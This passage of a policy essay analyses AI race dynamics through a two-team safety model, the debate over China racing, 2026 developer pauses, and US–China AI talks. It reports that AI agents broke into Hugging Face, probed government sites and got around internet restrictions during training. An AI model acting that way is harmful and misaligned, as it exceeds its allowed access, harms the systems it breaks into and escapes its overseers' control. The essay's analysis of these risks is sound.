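Suppose two teams both know that the leader's capability is higher by *g*. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level more than *g* below *s*, which gives it an expected value of just under *s* − *g*. Letting the leader win gives it an expected value of *s* × (1 − *e*), so overtaking is better whenever *s* is greater than *g* ÷ *e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most *g* ÷ *e* without giving the follower a reason to overtake, or full safety if *g* is at least as large as *e*.

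The table applies this result to invented numbers. Its last two rows add a safety rule, which the original model doesn't include.

| Situation | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0.2, enmity of 0.8 | Leader | 0.25 | 75% |
| Lead doubled to 0.4 | Leader | 0.5 | 50% |
| Lead of 0.2, enmity halved to 0.4 | Leader | 0.5 | 50% |
| As in the first row, but the leader must choose at least 0.5 | Follower | Just under 0.3 | Just over 70% |
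| As in the first row, but both must choose at least 0.5 | Leader | 0.7 | 30% |

These results give both sides some support. A longer lead makes the winner safer, as Aschenbrenner argued, and a strict rule that binds only the leader makes it lose. But a rule that required a safety level of 0.25 or less would not disadvantage the leader, and halving enmity reduces the danger as much as doubling the lead. A rule that binds both teams is by far the best option, because the follower can no longer win by neglecting safety, which lets the leader choose even more safety than the rule requires.

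Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger increases with the number of teams and with how much they know about everyone's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind knows how much safety it has to give up to stay ahead.

The model makes several strong assumptions: there is one race with one winner, a disaster harms every team equally, no team can steal or copy another's work, and every safety measure slows development. But frontier developers have so far released successive AI systems without any developer winning permanently, and a duty to protect those systems from theft could preserve the lead. The model is therefore most relevant to the future that the dominance doctrine predicts, in which the first sufficiently powerful AI decides everything.

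### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025) that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In 2024, for example, a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Rendall and colleagues, who quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion, add that China has not publicly behaved as if it were in such a race, and that neither country has imposed secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race. They also think that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in exaggerating the threat.

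In the two-team model above, how much care the leader can take without being overtaken depends on the follower's enmity. If Beijing doesn't much mind who builds superintelligence first, American developers can take more care even with a small lead. But talk of a race could persuade Chinese leaders that they have to join one.

Critics can object that public behaviour is poor evidence of what a secretive government is planning. Some Chinese companies do aim for superintelligence, including Alibaba, according to Amadori and colleagues. Ó hÉigeartaigh also accepts that AI might one day let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, which would be a reason to want to be first even if nobody else were trying. His argument does not address Knight's concerns either, because Chinese models could spread censorship or security flaws without any race to superintelligence.

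### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents took part. Later incidents involved an Australian government portal and several US government sites, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. These incidents did far less damage than the catastrophes that frontier bills are meant to prevent, but they showed that an American developer could lose control of its agents without any involvement by a foreign enemy.

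OpenAI and Anthropic then slowed some of their work. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post "Path to Astra". Anthropic said in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The Press Trust of India linked that decision to an agent that got around internet restrictions during training, while the Associated Press linked it to the agents that had probed government sites.

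A two-week pause is longer than any delay California's reporting duties are likely to cause. OpenAI evidently thought the risk, or the damage to its reputation, justified losing that much time. The pauses may not have cut the national lead by as much, because other American developers could continue.

The companies had also changed their public positions. OpenAI had warned about Chinese competition in 2025, but in May 2026 Chris Lehane proposed a global system for governing AI that could include China, Axios reported. By September OpenAI was asking for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta changed his position less. In August he wrote of the need to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and in September he suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, though Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns.

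Company employees also called for a slowdown in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed on its own to admitting outside evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed with the essay's main point and promised that OpenAI would admit them too.

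Amodei, who had warned the Senate in 2023 against a pause, now wanted tighter chip controls so that China could not use the extra time to catch up. This only partly addresses the China argument. A slowdown shrinks the lead less if the follower also slows, but chip controls might not slow China.

On 26 September Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 29 September he signed the voluntary White House accord with the leading developers.

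### The US–China dialogue

Trump made the remark about brakes just after agreeing with President Xi Jinping to set up a channel for urgent warnings about AI incidents. Bessent had said earlier that month that the United States was willing to discuss shared risks (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). China's commerce ministry described the discussions that followed as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

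In November Bessent said that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision made with AI. China promised more cooperation in its account of the meeting, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* noted. The details of the warning channel were still unsettled when they met. At the start of December, Trump and Xi were due to meet again in the middle of the month, at the G20 summit in Miami.

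Trump's position in Shenzhen was unclear. He told the other leaders that the United States opposed "globalist" regulation of AI, but he also said that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He may have meant that each country should write its own rules.

The talks are consistent with Bessent's claim that China negotiates because America is ahead, but the lead can't be the whole explanation. It was larger in 2023 than in 2026, when the two governments agreed on the warning channel. By then, Mythos and the runaway agents had given both governments more reason to worry. The talks also began with subjects on which neither side had to accept a permanent disadvantage, such as warnings about accidents and keeping models from terrorists. Limits on development would be a much harder test. An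 exchange of testing methods would be more useful if American developers had to run the tests, but Trump's pre-release testing programme is voluntary.

### Accepting the rivalry and keeping the rules

Someone can believe that the lead matters and still want binding safety rules, as Anthropic did when it backed both export controls and Illinois's audit bill. On this view, chip controls and security duties protect the lead, and the leader can give up some of it for testing and audits. Senators from both parties have also worried about chips. Chris Coons, a Democrat, opposed giving China access to Nvidia's most advanced chips, and Jim Banks, a Republican, wrote of a "dual mandate" to win the race while dealing with security challenges.

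Export controls without binding rules would leave an even longer lead, so the dispute is about how much one more month of lead is worth. Even a month's delay could be too long if that month would bring decisive military power. If it would mainly bring sales and prestige, a month of testing that prevents a serious accident is worthwhile.

Export controls could also increase the hostility that makes a race dangerous. In the race model, the leader's safety depends on its lead divided by the follower's enmity, so controls that lengthen the lead by a quarter don't make the leader safer if enmity also rises by a quarter. Days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington tightened its chip rules and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The two countries' leaders still promised to cooperate on AI, so export controls and cooperation could coexist at least for a while.

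Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research with rivals, since no country gains if another loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing methods for keeping AI under control could reduce the danger from Chinese models without shrinking the American lead, unless the methods also made those models more capable.
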